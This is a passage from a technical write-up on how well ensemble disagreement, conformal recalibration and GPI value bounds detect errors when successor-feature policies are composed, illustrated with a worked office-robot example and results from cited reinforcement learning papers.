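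If the true variance is 1, the variance estimated from five networks will fall between 0.18 and 2.37 in nine cases out of ten. If two components are equally uncertain and each has five networks, the higher estimated variance will be more than six times the lower in one comparison out of ten. The relative standard deviation of the variance estimate is 100% for three networks, 38% for 15 and 24% for 35, and reducing it to 10% takes 201 networks.

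Adding outputs to a single model takes less compute than training more networks. According to the same theorem, M pairs of outputs from u and g are equivalent to M + 1 separate networks, even if the outputs share their hidden layers. In one illustration, Zanger and colleagues used 128 outputs, which would reduce the relative standard deviation to 12.5%. In finite networks, outputs that share hidden layers are probably not fully independent, which would make the gain smaller.

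Noise of this size may also explain part of the low R² that Armengol Urpí and colleagues found with five networks. In the maze, the trace sums the variances of 100 features, so it is fairly precise, while the variance of the value comes from a single projection. Suppose the true values of the two were exactly proportional, as the infinite-width theory implies for vectors z of equal length, and the true variance differed by about 35% from one z to another. Sampling noise alone would then reduce R² to about 0.18 for a single state and action. Averaging over many states and actions, as in the paper, removes some of this noise, but perhaps not much, because the same five networks supply every estimate.

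Five networks also cannot disagree in every direction. Their deviations from the average sum to zero, so Σ has rank at most four, and with 50 features the disagreement is exactly zero for many task vectors. A user who picks a task without looking at the ensemble is unlikely to choose one of these, but a system that searches for tasks with low disagreement will find them, whether or not the estimates there are accurate.

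### Where the variance enters the GPI rule

A composed policy can use the variance in two ways. It can choose as before, by the highest average estimate, and report the disagreement for the component behind that estimate. Or it can subtract a penalty from every component's value before taking the maximum:

π(s) = argmaxₐ maxᵢ [ ψ̄ᵢ(s, a) · w − κ · √(wᵀ Σᵢ(s, a) w) ]

where κ sets the size of the penalty. On the robot's mixed task, with made-up standard deviations except for π3 on action a, κ = 1 gives:

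| Component and action | Average estimate | Standard deviation | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| π1, a | 4.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| π2, a | 3.0 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| π3, a | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| π1, b | 3.5 | 0.3 | 3.2 |
| π2, b | 4.0 | 0.3 | 3.7 |
| π3, b | 4.0 | 0.3 | 3.7 |

Without the penalty, the robot takes action a because of π1 and reports a standard deviation of 1.0. With the penalty, it still takes a, but because of π3, whose networks agree. The alarm in the first case is therefore partly false, because the action has a value of 4.0 that does not depend on the doubtful estimate of 4.5. It would be more useful if the robot also reported whether another component supports the same action with less disagreement.

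Without π3 in the library, the penalty would make the robot take b, at 3.7, instead of a, at 3.5. This loses 0.5 if the estimate for π1 is correct and gains 1 if π1 is really worth only 3. The penalty has no effect on the choice when all the candidates are equally uncertain, even if very uncertain, so it does not replace an alarm.

Gimelfarb and colleagues subtract their risk penalty before taking the maximum, and show that otherwise the composed policy can lose its components' risk aversion. In their example, an agent crosses a grid with two types of traps. One component learned its route when both types were harmful and the other when neither was, and on the new task only one type is harmful. Each component is optimal for a risk-averse agent on its own task. The composed policy found the best risk-averse route when the evaluation included the penalty, but missed it when the evaluation used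 only expected returns. Gimelfarb and colleagues also proved a version of the GPI guarantee for the entropic utility. That proof does not carry over to a disagreement penalty, which corrects an uncertain estimate and is not part of the agent's objective. The ordinary guarantee still applies, but subtracting a disagreement penalty can increase ε, the largest difference between the values used and the true ones.

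Selection also distorts the reported disagreement. Suppose three components have the same average estimate and the same true standard deviation of 1, and each has five networks. The penalised rule picks the component with the smallest sample standard deviation, which averages 0.66, so the system understates its uncertainty by about a third. Choosing by the average estimate alone avoids this if the errors are normal, because the mean and variance of a normal sample are independent. A system that needs the penalty can instead compute the reported disagreement from networks that were not used to make the choice, much as double Q-learning separates choosing an action from evaluating it, but this leaves fewer networks for each step.

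## How well ensemble spread matches the actual error

Four networks that disagree by 0.71 about a value may be wrong by more or less than that. Calibration, the match between stated uncertainty and actual error, involves ranking, scale and coverage, which are not equally important for detecting extrapolation.

### Ranking, scale and coverage

An uncertainty estimate ranks states correctly if it is higher where the errors are larger. It has the right scale if a standard deviation of 1 goes with errors of about 1. It has the right coverage if its intervals contain the true value as often as stated, for example 95% of the time. An estimate can do well on one of these and fail on another, as three made-up estimators show:

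| State | Actual error | Estimator A | Estimator B | Estimator C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 1.14 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 1.14 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.14 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.14 | 0.2 |

Estimator A ranks the states perfectly, but its standard deviations are ten times too small, and its intervals of two standard deviations contain none of the four true values. Estimator B has the right scale on average (the root mean square error is 1.14) and its intervals contain all four values, but it can't distinguish the states. Estimator C also has the right average scale, but it ranks the states in reverse order and its intervals contain only two of the four values.

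Ranking matters most for a detector. With estimator A, any threshold between 0.04 and 0.1 catches the two bad states, while no threshold helps with B. Scale matters when one threshold has to work for several tasks, because an estimator can rank states well within each task but badly across tasks. Engineers need coverage only to state how often the alarm will miss an error of a given size.

Many studies measure ranking by the Pearson correlation between the stated uncertainty and the size of the error. Even for an ideal estimator, this correlation is below 1. Suppose the errors are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 in half the states and 3 in the other half, and the estimator reports these values exactly. The correlation is 0.51, because individual errors are often small even where large ones are common. For normal errors centred on zero, the correlation can't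 exceed 0.80.

### Errors that the networks share

Networks with the same architecture and the same training data tend to make some of the same mistakes. Suppose each network's error is a shared part b plus an independent part with variance v. For the average of K networks,

expected squared error = b² + v/K

but the variance among the networks estimates only v. With b = 2, v = 0.25 and K = 5, the average is typically off by 2.01, while the networks differ by only 0.5. If b were zero, the average would be off by about 0.22, and the same 0.5 would be too high. The spread can therefore err in either direction, and adding networks does not reduce b.

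*Position* (2025) demonstrates the effect on a synthetic dataset with almost no noise, where the ensemble's average prediction was systematically wrong but its epistemic uncertainty stayed low. The networks also predicted the noise level, and their estimates were too high because they included part of the networks' own error. Methods that use dropout, bootstrapping or priors on the weights can have the same problem, because each of these favours some functions over others and so introduces bias.

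According to *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024), existing estimates of epistemic uncertainty generally do not match the distance between prediction and truth when the model cannot represent the truth or has not fully learned it. Even the largest models probably underfit somewhere. Evidential deep learning, in which a single network predicts its own uncertainty, tends to overstate that uncertainty because of its training objective.

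### Shared and independent training targets

Value learning has a source of miscalibration that ordinary regression does not. Many methods for fixed datasets train all their Q-networks towards one cautious target, such as the reward plus the discounted average prediction for the next state minus the standard deviation of the predictions. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) proved that sharing a target in this way can make estimates that are meant to be cautious too optimistic.

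Their analysis covers very wide networks that differ only in their random starting weights. Let d be the part of a network's starting function that fitting the data does not remove. Let C contain the weights with which the networks generalise from the recorded steps to the next states and actions, and let B = 1 + γC + γ²C² + … add up these effects over time. The cautious estimate is the ordinary value estimate minus a penalty:

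independent targets: penalty = SD(B · d)

shared targets: penalty = B · SD(d)

With independent targets, each network's error propagates separately through time and the standard deviation is taken at the end, so the penalty cannot be negative. With shared targets, the standard deviation is taken first and then multiplied by the weights in C. Some of those weights can be negative, so the penalty can also be negative, which turns it into a bonus.

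Suppose SD(d) is 0.5 in one state and 2 in the next, the two errors are uncorrelated, and the discounted weight between the states is −0.5. Shared targets give a penalty of 0.5 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, while independent targets give √(0.5² + 1²) = 1.12. If the weight were +0.5, the penalty would be 1.5 with shared targets and still 1.12 with independent targets.

Shared targets also stop disagreement from passing back to earlier states, so in this example the networks' spread in the first state is only 0.5. Chenreddy and Delage (2026) note in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a shared target may remove the spread completely unless engineers add a prior, stop training early or do something similar.

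Shared cautious targets are even harder to define for successor features, because no single target is cautious for every task. For example, a low estimate of future mail deliveries is cautious if mail has a positive weight but optimistic if the weight is negative.

Ghasemipour and colleagues also tested their result with linear models on small random datasets. They ran 1,000 simulations and discarded those in which value learning could diverge. In 221 of the remaining simulations, at least one state-action pair received a bonus instead of a penalty.

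They then built a method with independent targets, Model Standard-deviation Gradients (MSG), which uses the average minus a multiple of the standard deviation to improve the policy. In its hardest test, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a large maze after training on recordings of other walks. The normalised scores for two datasets were:

| Dataset | Implicit Q-learning, the best earlier method in the comparison | MSG, 4 networks | MSG, 64 networks |
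|---|---|---|---|
| Large maze, "play" | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large maze, "diverse" | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

Versions with shared targets differ from MSG by only two lines of code, but they failed completely on the mazes with either number of networks. Ensembles whose members share most of their weights take less compute, but they were also very unreliable on the mazes. On simpler locomotion tasks, using the lowest of four estimates as a shared target worked as well as MSG. Increasing the number of networks to 64 significantly worsened this shared-target method's results in 7 of 12 settings.

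These scores measure returns, not calibration, but they suggest that independent training preserves useful information in the spread. Ghasemipour and colleagues also found that datasets containing only expert behaviour can require an extra penalty on actions outside the data. They believe an ensemble cannot predict a sensible range of values for poor actions if its training data contains none. The office robot's π3, which learned from demonstrations, could have this problem.

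### Starting weights and randomised priors

Far from the data, the spread depends on the networks' initial random functions. In the wide-network limit, doubling the outputs of all these functions doubles the spread even with the same data, so the absolute size of the spread is partly a design choice.

A randomised prior makes this choice explicit. Each ensemble member is the sum of a trainable network f and a fixed random function g. Training makes the sum fit the data, so f cancels the differences between the random functions there, and elsewhere the differences remain. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, build g from random cosine waves. The correlation between its values at two inputs is approximately

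exp(−distance² / (2ℓ²))

where the length scale ℓ determines how far a data point's influence reaches. Suppose a single data point fixes the function exactly at one input. At a distance of 1, the remaining standard deviation is 99% of the original one for ℓ = 0.5, 80% for ℓ = 1 and 25% for ℓ = 4. The same state can thus count as almost unknown or fairly familiar. Diaz-Bone and colleagues chose ℓ separately for each environment according to how well the agent explored, which gave 1 in three environments and 7.5 in two.

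In value learning, the prior also disturbs the training targets. If Q = f + g, the trainable part learns as if the reward were

r + γ · g(s′, a′) − g(s, a)

The two added terms are the negative of the artificial reward that Zanger and colleagues used, but here they are combined with the real reward. With the random values from that example, f would learn from rewards that are 1.1 too low in s₁ and 1.9 too low in s₂.

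Diaz-Bone and colleagues separate the two again with temporal uncertainty difference (TUD) learning. A base network learns the average value from the real rewards. A second network, the corrector, learns to cancel g in the states the agent has visited. A third network adds up what the corrector will fail to cancel on later steps. The members should then disagree only where the data are sparse or where the policy is heading for such states.

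### Correlations between spread and error

To test TUD, the researchers froze a partly trained policy for swinging up a pole on a cart and trained only the value networks, for two million steps. They did the same with a simulated running "cheetah". For each task, they chose six body configurations, ranging from common to hardly ever reached by the policy, and set one velocity to 20 different values in each. They used the average return of 16 simulated runs from each of these 120 states as its true value.

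On the pole task, TUD improved the correlation between the predicted standard deviation and the value error across the length scales tested. On the cheetah, it did so only for length scales of 2.5 and above. The paper plots these correlations without stating their values, and each setting had three training runs, so the direction of the change is better established than its size. Ordinary value learning gave nearly the same spread in familiar and unfamiliar states of the pole task, so an alarm based on spread would be useless there. With TUD, the spread was lower in familiar states, but the value estimates in some unfamiliar ones remained poor. Diaz-Bone and colleagues state that their uncertainty bands are not calibrated intervals, so the improvement is in how well the spread ranks states by error, not in how reliably the bands contain the true value.

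The numbers for ordinary regression come from eight standard datasets, each with the middle third of the examples along one input withheld. The detection score in the table is the chance that a badly predicted withheld example has a higher estimated uncertainty than a familiar one, so guessing would score 0.5. The bootstrapped ensemble trains its members on randomly reweighted copies of the data.

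| Method | Detection score | Correlation with error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped ensemble | 0.734 | 0.304 |
| Random neural networks as priors | 0.749 | 0.177 |
| Cosine priors, ℓ = 0.25 | 0.844 | 0.176 |
| Cosine priors, ℓ = 0.5 | 0.802 | 0.191 |

The cosine priors were best at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but the bootstrapped ensemble tracked the size of the errors better. One likely reason is that, in this test, the priors and their correctors used only the inputs, so their spread could reflect distance from the data but not how hard the function was to learn. Even for the bootstrapped ensemble, the correlation between spread and error ranged from 0.005 on one dataset to 0.617 on another. The errors are approximate because the reference was a network trained on the full dataset.

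The detection score also somewhat overstates how well the priors would work as an alarm, because it excludes withheld examples that the network predicts well. False alarms on unfamiliar but harmless inputs therefore do not count, and a composed policy may encounter many such inputs.

### Conformal recalibration

Conformal prediction is a general way to set a limit on error that holds with at least a chosen probability. Engineers hold back some data, compute an error score for each example and sort the scores. With 99 examples, a new example's score will be no higher than the 90th smallest at least 90% of the time. This requires the new example to be exchangeable with the old ones, as it is if all of them are random draws from the same source.

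Upadhyay (2026), in *UNIQ*, applies this to an ensemble of value networks. The score for a recorded step is

|r + γ · V(s′) − V(s)|

where V is the ensemble's value estimate for a state. The method computes the 90% limit, q, from a fifth of the dataset and divides the standard deviation in every state by q. Upadhyay's reason is that a standard deviation of 0.5 can be high in one domain and low in another.

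Dividing by a single number changes the scale but not the ranking of states within a task. The score also differs from the value error. In a deterministic environment with γ = 0.99, if the estimates are 10 too high everywhere, each score is only 0.1. The coverage guarantee applies to these scores, not to the ensemble's spread. Upadhyay describes q as a scale factor rather than a guarantee for individual states.

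UNIQ averaged 85.2 on nine simulated locomotion tasks, against 81.6 for implicit Q-learning, but the experiments did not measure how often an interval contained the true value. The test of the recalibration is inconclusive. On one dataset for a simulated hopper, the full method scored 59.3 and a version without recalibration scored 16.1, but the full method subtracted no spread from its training targets, while the other version subtracted one standard deviation. When the recalibrated version also subtracted one standard deviation, it scored 13.7. All three scores come from single training runs.

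The same experiments suggest that a fixed multiple of the spread can transfer badly between datasets. When the penalty rose from zero to one standard deviation, the score fell from 58.1 to 13.7 on this dataset but rose from 45.4 to 54.9 on another dataset for the same hopper.

### What ensembles do capture

Part of the case for ensembles is that simpler substitutes often do worse, as in the maze experiments. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, offer an explanation. They measure epistemic uncertainty by how much knowing the model's true parameters would reduce uncertainty about an answer. They prove that, with enough data and under certain assumptions, one can estimate this quantity by training networks on randomly reweighted copies of the dataset.

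Their estimate has two parts. One comes from the choice of data and the other from randomness in training, such as the starting weights. An ordinary ensemble trains every network on the same data, so it can only capture the training part. Jain and Bates compared the sizes on four classification tasks:

| Dataset | Data part, relative to training part | Ordinary ensemble, relative to training part | Rank correlation of ensemble and training part |
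|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet images | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Skin lesions | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| News articles | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

On these figures, an ordinary ensemble captures roughly 54% to 78% of the total. It ranks examples by the training part almost correctly. This is encouraging for a detector, because a fairly steady underestimate leaves the ranking intact and can be corrected with a scale factor.

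However, the comparison is with another uncertainty estimate, not with actual errors. The theory assumes that the model can represent the truth, which excludes the shared bias b, and the experiments do not include value learning. If most of the spread comes from training randomness, averaging several networks removes much of that error, so the spread overstates the error that remains in the average. Jain and Bates suggest that a larger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than additional data would.

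### When the task vector changes

A composed policy uses its uncertainty estimates on tasks where nobody has checked them. The simplest problem is that the ensemble's standard deviation scales with the length of w, as the between-policy spread does. In the earlier example with four networks for π3, an alarm with a threshold of 1 would go off for w = (2, 0) but not for w = (1, 0), although the same behaviour is best for both tasks. Dividing the spread by the length of w solves this.

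A change in the direction of w is harder to correct for. Suppose all four networks overestimate by one coffee and one mail, in addition to their individual errors. Then the average estimate is (5, 5) instead of (4, 4), but Σ is unchanged.

| Task vector | Standard deviation | Actual error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.71 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.71 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 1.41 | 0 |

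Multiplying the spread by 1.41 gives exactly the right error on the two training tasks, but no factor does on the other two. In general, let E be the average of eeᵀ, where e is the error in the successor features. The expected squared value error on a task with weights w is wᵀEw, so a factor c works for every task only if E = c²Σ. Checking this through values alone takes three different tasks for two features and 1,275 for 50.

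It is more efficient to check the successor features directly. Whenever a component runs, the system can record the discounted total of every feature and compare it with ψ. One run then provides information about all tasks. If the error in ψ is at most 1.5 long in 95% of cases, the value error in those cases is at most 1.5 times the length of w, whichever w the user picks. That is 1.5 on the coffee task and 1.06 on the mixed one. (Totals from single runs also vary by chance, which makes such limits wider.)

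The recalibration in UNIQ is also easy to repeat for a new task. With successor features, the score becomes |(φ + γ · ψ(s′, a′) − ψ(s, a)) · w|, which the system can compute from old data. The spread and q both grow in proportion to the length of w, so that length cancels out. The score still doesn't detect a constant error in the values or address selection.

### When the rule selects the highest estimate

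The GPI rule picks the highest of several estimates, and this breaks coverage even if every estimate is perfectly calibrated on its own. Suppose ten components are equally good, their errors are independent and normal with the same standard deviation, and each estimate has a 5% chance of exceeding its upper 95% limit. This limit is the true value plus 1.645 standard deviations. The highest estimate exceeds its limit whenever at least one of the ten does, which has a probability of

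1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

If the standard deviations differ, the 40% applies to the estimate that is highest relative to its own limit. The figure falls to 14% with three components and rises to 99% with a hundred.

The selected estimate exceeds its limit less often when one component is clearly the best or the errors are correlated, and the maximisation bias is smaller in the same cases. With errors of standard deviation 1, the selected estimate exceeds its limit about 5% of the time on the robot's coffee task and about 13% on the mixed task. For ten equal components, the rate falls from 40% with independent errors to about 11.5% with a correlation of 0.9.

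One fix is to set a stricter limit for each component. If each of ten components has a 0.5% chance of an error beyond its limit, the chance that any of them does is at most 5%, however the errors are correlated. For normal errors, this moves the limit from 1.645 to 2.58 standard deviations. It also requires estimating rare errors accurately, so a conformal limit would need at least 199 held-out examples per component instead of 19.

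Using one estimator to choose a component and another to report its value, as in double Q-learning, avoids the need for the wider limit. If the reporting estimator's errors are independent of the choice, its ordinary 95% limit remains valid for the selected component. But that limit must be calibrated in the states where the rule selects that component, and the method fails if both estimators share an error. Neither separate estimators nor the wider limit makes a threshold valid for a new direction of w.

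Calibrating all components and all tasks together addresses both problems. For each held-back state and action, engineers compute the following score for every component and keep the highest:

√( eᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ e )

Here I is the identity matrix, and the small constant λ keeps the limit above zero when the networks agree. If q is the 95% limit for this highest score, then in those 95% of cases every component's value error on every task is at most

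q · √( wᵀ (Σ + λI) w )

For the example with one extra coffee and one extra mail, λ = 0.5 gives a score of 2. If q is also 2, the limit is 2 on the coffee task and 1 on the mixed task, where the actual error is 1. To cover the choice of action as well, the maximum must include every action the rule compares.

This limit varies with the ensemble's disagreement, unlike a fixed limit on the length of the error, so it can serve as an alarm. On the task (1, −1), however, the limit is 3.46 although the actual error is zero, so a limit that covers every task can be very loose on some of them.

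Engineers can get a tighter limit by calibrating the composed policy as a whole. They run the library on held-out tasks and compare the highest estimate with the return from following the selected component. The scores from this comparison already include the effect of selecting the highest estimate. For ten equal components, the limit is 2.57 standard deviations if their errors are independent, but only about 2.1 if the errors have a correlation of 0.9. Dividing the scores by the length of w removes the dependence on scale. The guarantee still requires the new task to be exchangeable with the held-out ones, which isn't the case when a user picks an unusual w.

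Upadhyay describes two possible extensions that relax this requirement. The first gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new situation, which requires knowing how much more likely each example is there than in the calibration data. The second adjusts the limit during use. For a 5% error rate, it raises the limit by 0.95η after every miss and lowers it by 0.05η otherwise, where η is the step size. Over many tasks, the error rate approaches 5% even if the tasks change, but this gives no guarantee about the error on the next task.

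## Failures on which all the estimates agree

Even a perfectly calibrated ensemble can support a bad policy. It estimates what each component would earn on the task w in the environment that produced the training data. It does not account for any part of the user's reward that w cannot express, any policy missing from the library, or any later change in the environment. Disagreement can stay at zero in each of these cases, so engineers need other checks to detect them.

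### Rewards that the features cannot express

If no task vector reproduces the intended reward r, the system fits the closest w and leaves a remainder, e = r − φ · w. A value is a sum of rewards, so it splits in the same way:

Q_r(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w + Q_e(s, a)

Here Q_e is the expected discounted sum of the remainder e under the same policy. Network k of an ensemble estimates ψ and outputs the value ψₖ · w. The variance of these outputs is wᵀΣw, which does not contain e. More data and more networks improve the estimate of ψ, but the value estimates still omit Q_e.

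Suppose the people in the office value a clean coffee at 1, a spilled one at −1 and mail at 0. The robot has no feature for spills, and in its labelled data one coffee in five is spilled. Regression then gives coffee a weight of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. If π1 spills half of its coffees and π3 spills none, their values on action a are:

| | π1 | π3 |
|---|---|---|
| Coffees (discounted) | 8 | 4 |
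| Estimated value, ψ · w | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Missing value, Q_e | −4.8 | 1.6 |
| True value | 0 | 4 |

The robot prefers π1, which is worth nothing, to π3. Every network can have exactly the right ψ, so the ensemble gives no warning.

Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, points out that any short task vector lumps different rewards together. A second user who values every coffee at 0.6, spilled or not, would get the same w as the first, and so the same policy and the same disagreement. Ollivier proves that acting on the fitted reward is the best strategy on average if rewards are white noise, meaning that each state's reward is independent of every other's. The remainder then averages zero for any given w. This generally fails for other distributions of rewards, such as a reward for reaching one particular place. The proof also shows that the best policy for a given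 w is an optimal policy for the average of the rewards that share it, with no extra caution about which of those rewards the user meant.

The reward-fitting residual, r − φ · w on steps with known rewards, does distinguish the two users. It is zero for the second user. For the first, it is 0.4 on clean coffees and −1.6 on spilled ones, so the average squared residual per coffee is 0.8 × 0.4² + 0.2 × 1.6² = 0.64. The average squared reward per coffee is 1, so the fit misses 64% of it. Engineers should report the residual as a share of the squared reward, because the raw average can look harmless. If only one step in fifty delivers coffee, the average squared residual over all steps is just 0.013.

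The check requires reward labels, so it isn't available when a user sets the weights by hand. It compares w with the labels, not with what people want. If the labellers ignored spills, the residual is zero even though the robot still spills the coffee.

### Why a small residual does not guarantee a good policy

*Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* gives a bound on the reward lost by acting on a fitted reward:

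loss ≤ (difference in visits) × (largest reward error)

The first factor measures how differently the optimal policies for the true and fitted rewards visit the states. Each policy's discounted visits add up to 1/(1−γ), so this factor is at most 2/(1−γ). The proof uses the fact that the policy optimal for the fitted reward does at least as well on that reward as the policy optimal for the true reward. The first policy can do worse on the true reward only because the errors raise the fitted reward more in the states it visits than in those the second policy visits.

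The bound depends on the largest error over all states, while least squares minimises the average squared error over the dataset. Rare states have little effect on that average, even if they matter most. Suppose a dataset has 890 steps without reward, 100 ordinary deliveries worth 1 and 10 urgent ones worth 2. The only feature is 1 for an ordinary delivery and 0.9 for an urgent one. Least squares gives it a weight of 1.09, so the predicted reward is 1.09 for an ordinary delivery and 0.98 for an urgent one. The squared error is only 8% of the total squared reward, but the ranking is reversed. If the robot can make either kind of delivery at every step and γ = 0.9, it chooses ordinary deliveries and earns 10 instead of 20. This loss of 10 is within the bound of 20.4.

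A large residual can also be harmless. If every policy spilled exactly one coffee in five, the fit would still miss 64% of the squared reward, but the missing value would be zero for every policy. The missing value depends only on the residuals at the steps a component takes. If engineers have reward labels for a component's own runs, they can estimate Q_e directly by summing the discounted residuals along each run and averaging the sums. Q_e is −4.8 for π1 and 1.6 for π3.

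Learning Q_e from little data is difficult, though. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method, ReLA, which trains an extra network to predict Q_e while the agent practises the new task. In the paper on task inference, ReLA had 20 labelled practice episodes per task and succeeded in 20.8% of attempts on average, across nine navigation and manipulation tasks and five kinds of learned features. Plain least squares, without practice, succeeded in 28.7%.

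Asadulaev and colleagues propose a method that needs no practice. It estimates how much more often a policy would visit each recorded step than the dataset does, and weights the true rewards by this ratio. The estimated ratio is linear in the model's own features before the method applies a nonlinear step to keep it positive. Without that step, the remainder from a least-squares fit would drop out of this estimate too, because its average product with every feature is zero. Asadulaev and colleagues report consistent gains over earlier methods, but in the task-inference paper's comparison, which used a forward-backward model, the method's average success rate was 40.2%, against 40.8% for least squares. Success rose from 7.6% to 33.5% on one manipulation task and fell from 69.9% to 51.9% on one maze task.

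The task-inference paper's method, BLS, is designed to keep the predicted rewards in the right order. It divides the labelled states into a high-reward and a low-reward group, then adjusts the task vector to raise the lowest predictions in the first group and lower the highest in the second. Another loss term keeps the predictions close to those of least squares. The average success rate on the nine tasks rose from 28.7% to 35.1%. The gains were generally smaller on tasks with more frequent rewards, but BLS improved results on 18 of 20 control tasks and 42 of 45 humanoid tasks.

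BLS changes only the task vector and leaves the policies frozen, so the model already contained better policies than the ones least squares had picked. As the paper acknowledges, the idea that similar reward rankings lead to similar behaviour is an empirical observation, not a theorem.

Adding features did not solve the problem. On a maze task for a simulated four-legged robot, going from 50 to 500 features with the same number of labelled samples lowered the success rate of least squares from 74.3% to 9.2% and that of BLS from 87.7% to 79.6%. More features usually let a regression fit its samples more closely, so the residual on those samples probably shrank while the policy got much worse. A residual on held-back samples would at least reveal overfitting.

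### Behaviours missing from the library

If w is exactly right, the residual is zero, but the library may still lack a suitable policy. Two bounds on the best achievable value help detect this. The highest component value is a lower bound, because the optimal policy does at least as well as any component. The weighted sum of the training tasks' optimal values, the ceiling from the section on between-policy spread, is an upper bound.

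Nemecek and Parr proved the upper bound for non-negative weights with a positive sum, which excludes the robot's meeting task, w = (−1, −1). Kim, Park and Kim (2022), in *Constrained GPI for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, extended it to any linear combination, w = α₁·w₁ + α₂·w₂ + …, with positive or negative weights:

Q_opt(s, a; w) ≤ Σᵢ max( αᵢ · Q_opt(s, a; wᵢ), αᵢ · Cᵢ )

Here Cᵢ is a value that no policy can fall below on training task i, such as the lowest possible reward divided by 1 − γ. A positive weight selects the first term, as before. With a negative weight, a policy would do best by earning as little as possible on that training task, so the second term applies. No step on the coffee and mail tasks has a negative reward, so both C's are zero and the ceiling for the meeting task is zero.

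| Task, action a | Highest component value | Ceiling | Distance between them | Between-policy spread | Known loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, (1, 0) | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2.87 | 0 |
| Mixed, (0.5, 0.5) | 4.5 | 6.5 | 2 | 0.62 | 1.5 |
| Meeting, (−1, −1) | −6 | 0 | 6 | 1.25 | 6 |

With the meeting task included, the distance between the bounds still ranks the tasks correctly, but the spread still does not. The best component is provably optimal when the bounds coincide, as they do on the coffee task.

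The ceiling can also reveal estimates that are wrong in the same way. If five networks all value a policy at 9 on the mixed task, they agree perfectly, but no policy can earn more than 6.5. Kim and colleagues apply the bounds to systems where one network outputs successor features for any task vector. Such a network can be far off on tasks unlike those in training, such as avoiding goals it was trained to approach. Their method, constrained GPI, keeps the network's value estimates between the two bounds and requires no retraining. It clearly outperformed ordinary GPI in the Scavenger environment, with a simulated arm, and in three-dimensional rooms seen through first-person images. These results show that the bounds improve decisions, but they do not measure how well the distance between the bounds predicts failure.

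Nemecek and Parr did use the distance as an alarm. Their agent keeps a policy cache, which is a library that can grow. For each new task it computes

(upper bound − lower bound) / |lower bound|

in the starting state and learns a new policy if the result exceeds a threshold. Once the cache contains more policies than there are features, the agent can often write a new task as a combination of old ones in several ways. A linear program then finds the combination with the lowest ceiling. Suppose the robot has learned the policy with successor features (5.5, 6.5), which begins with action b, and that it is optimal for the mixed task. For a new task (0.6, 0.4), the ceiling on b drops from 6.4 to 6.0, and the highest component value rises from 4.0 to 5.9. The robot then knows that it can gain at most 0.1 by learning another policy.

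In one experiment, an agent crossed a grid with twelve objects on separate paths. Each of the twelve base tasks rewarded one object as well as reaching the goal. The agent then met 1,573 new tasks, each an equal mixture of two to five base tasks, in 10,000 different orders. The successor features were almost exact. As the threshold fell towards 0.2, the new policies mainly raised the lower bound, which made the cache more useful. Below 0.2, they mainly lowered the upper bound. Many of the alarms at strict thresholds therefore came from loose upper bounds rather than poor policies.

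Like the normalised spread, the relative distance depends on where zero is set. On action a of the mixed task, the bonus for staying switched on would reduce the distance from 0.44 to 0.14. Applying the formula to the whole starting state also gives a looser ceiling than applying it to each action. The optimal coffee policy starts with a and the optimal mail policy starts with b, so the state's ceiling is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 7 = 7.5, although neither action has a ceiling above 6.5.

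Estimation error weakens both bounds. If each estimated value can be off by up to ε, engineers must subtract ε from the component values and add it to each training task's optimal value. With ε = 1, the bounds on the mixed task move from 4.5 and 6.5 to 3.5 and 7.5. On the coffee task they become 7 and 9, so they no longer prove that π1 is optimal. Leaving out ε is risky because an error shared by all the estimates can leave the distance between the bounds unchanged. For example, if the estimates for all components are one coffee and one mail too high, both bounds on the mixed task rise by 1 and stay 2 apart.

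The upper bound also assumes that the components are optimal for their own training tasks. If training missed a better coffee policy worth 10 on action a, the upper bound for the mixed task should be 7.5, not 6.5. Adding an error term for π1's value can't correct this, because the estimate of what π1 earns may be exact.

### Teammates who change each other's environment

The GPI guarantee assumes that the environment stays the same when the system switches policies. In a team, each agent's environment includes the other agents, which may be switching policies too. *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* (Zhao and Li, 2026) studies teams in which each agent applies the GPI rule to its own library. Each agent's stored values come from runs in which its teammates followed the same library entry, so they go out of date as soon as a teammate makes a different choice.

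Zhao and Li prove that such a team can do worse than the best entry in its library, even if each agent's reward depends only on its own action. Their example has two agents, each of which acts twice. If both choose the same first action, they enter branch A, and otherwise branch B. The rewards are:

| | Agent 1, action 0 | Agent 1, action 1 | Agent 2, action 0 | Agent 2, action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
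| First step | 33 | 48 | 56 | 94 |
| Branch A | 36 | 60 | 119 | 84 |
| Branch B | 101 | 27 | 59 | 34 |

In the best library entry, agent 1 starts with action 0 and agent 2 with action 1. They enter branch B, where both choose action 0, and the team earns 33 + 94 + 101 + 59 = 287.

When the agents recombine their policies, agent 1 still expects agent 2 to start with action 1. It values action 0 at 33 + 101 = 134 and action 1 at only 84, so it chooses action 0. Agent 2 expects agent 1 to start with action 0. It values action 0 at 56 + 119 = 175 and action 1 at 153, so it also chooses action 0. The team ends up in branch A and earns 33 + 56 + 60 + 119 = 268. The values of the chosen actions add up to 309, and the best possible total is 321.

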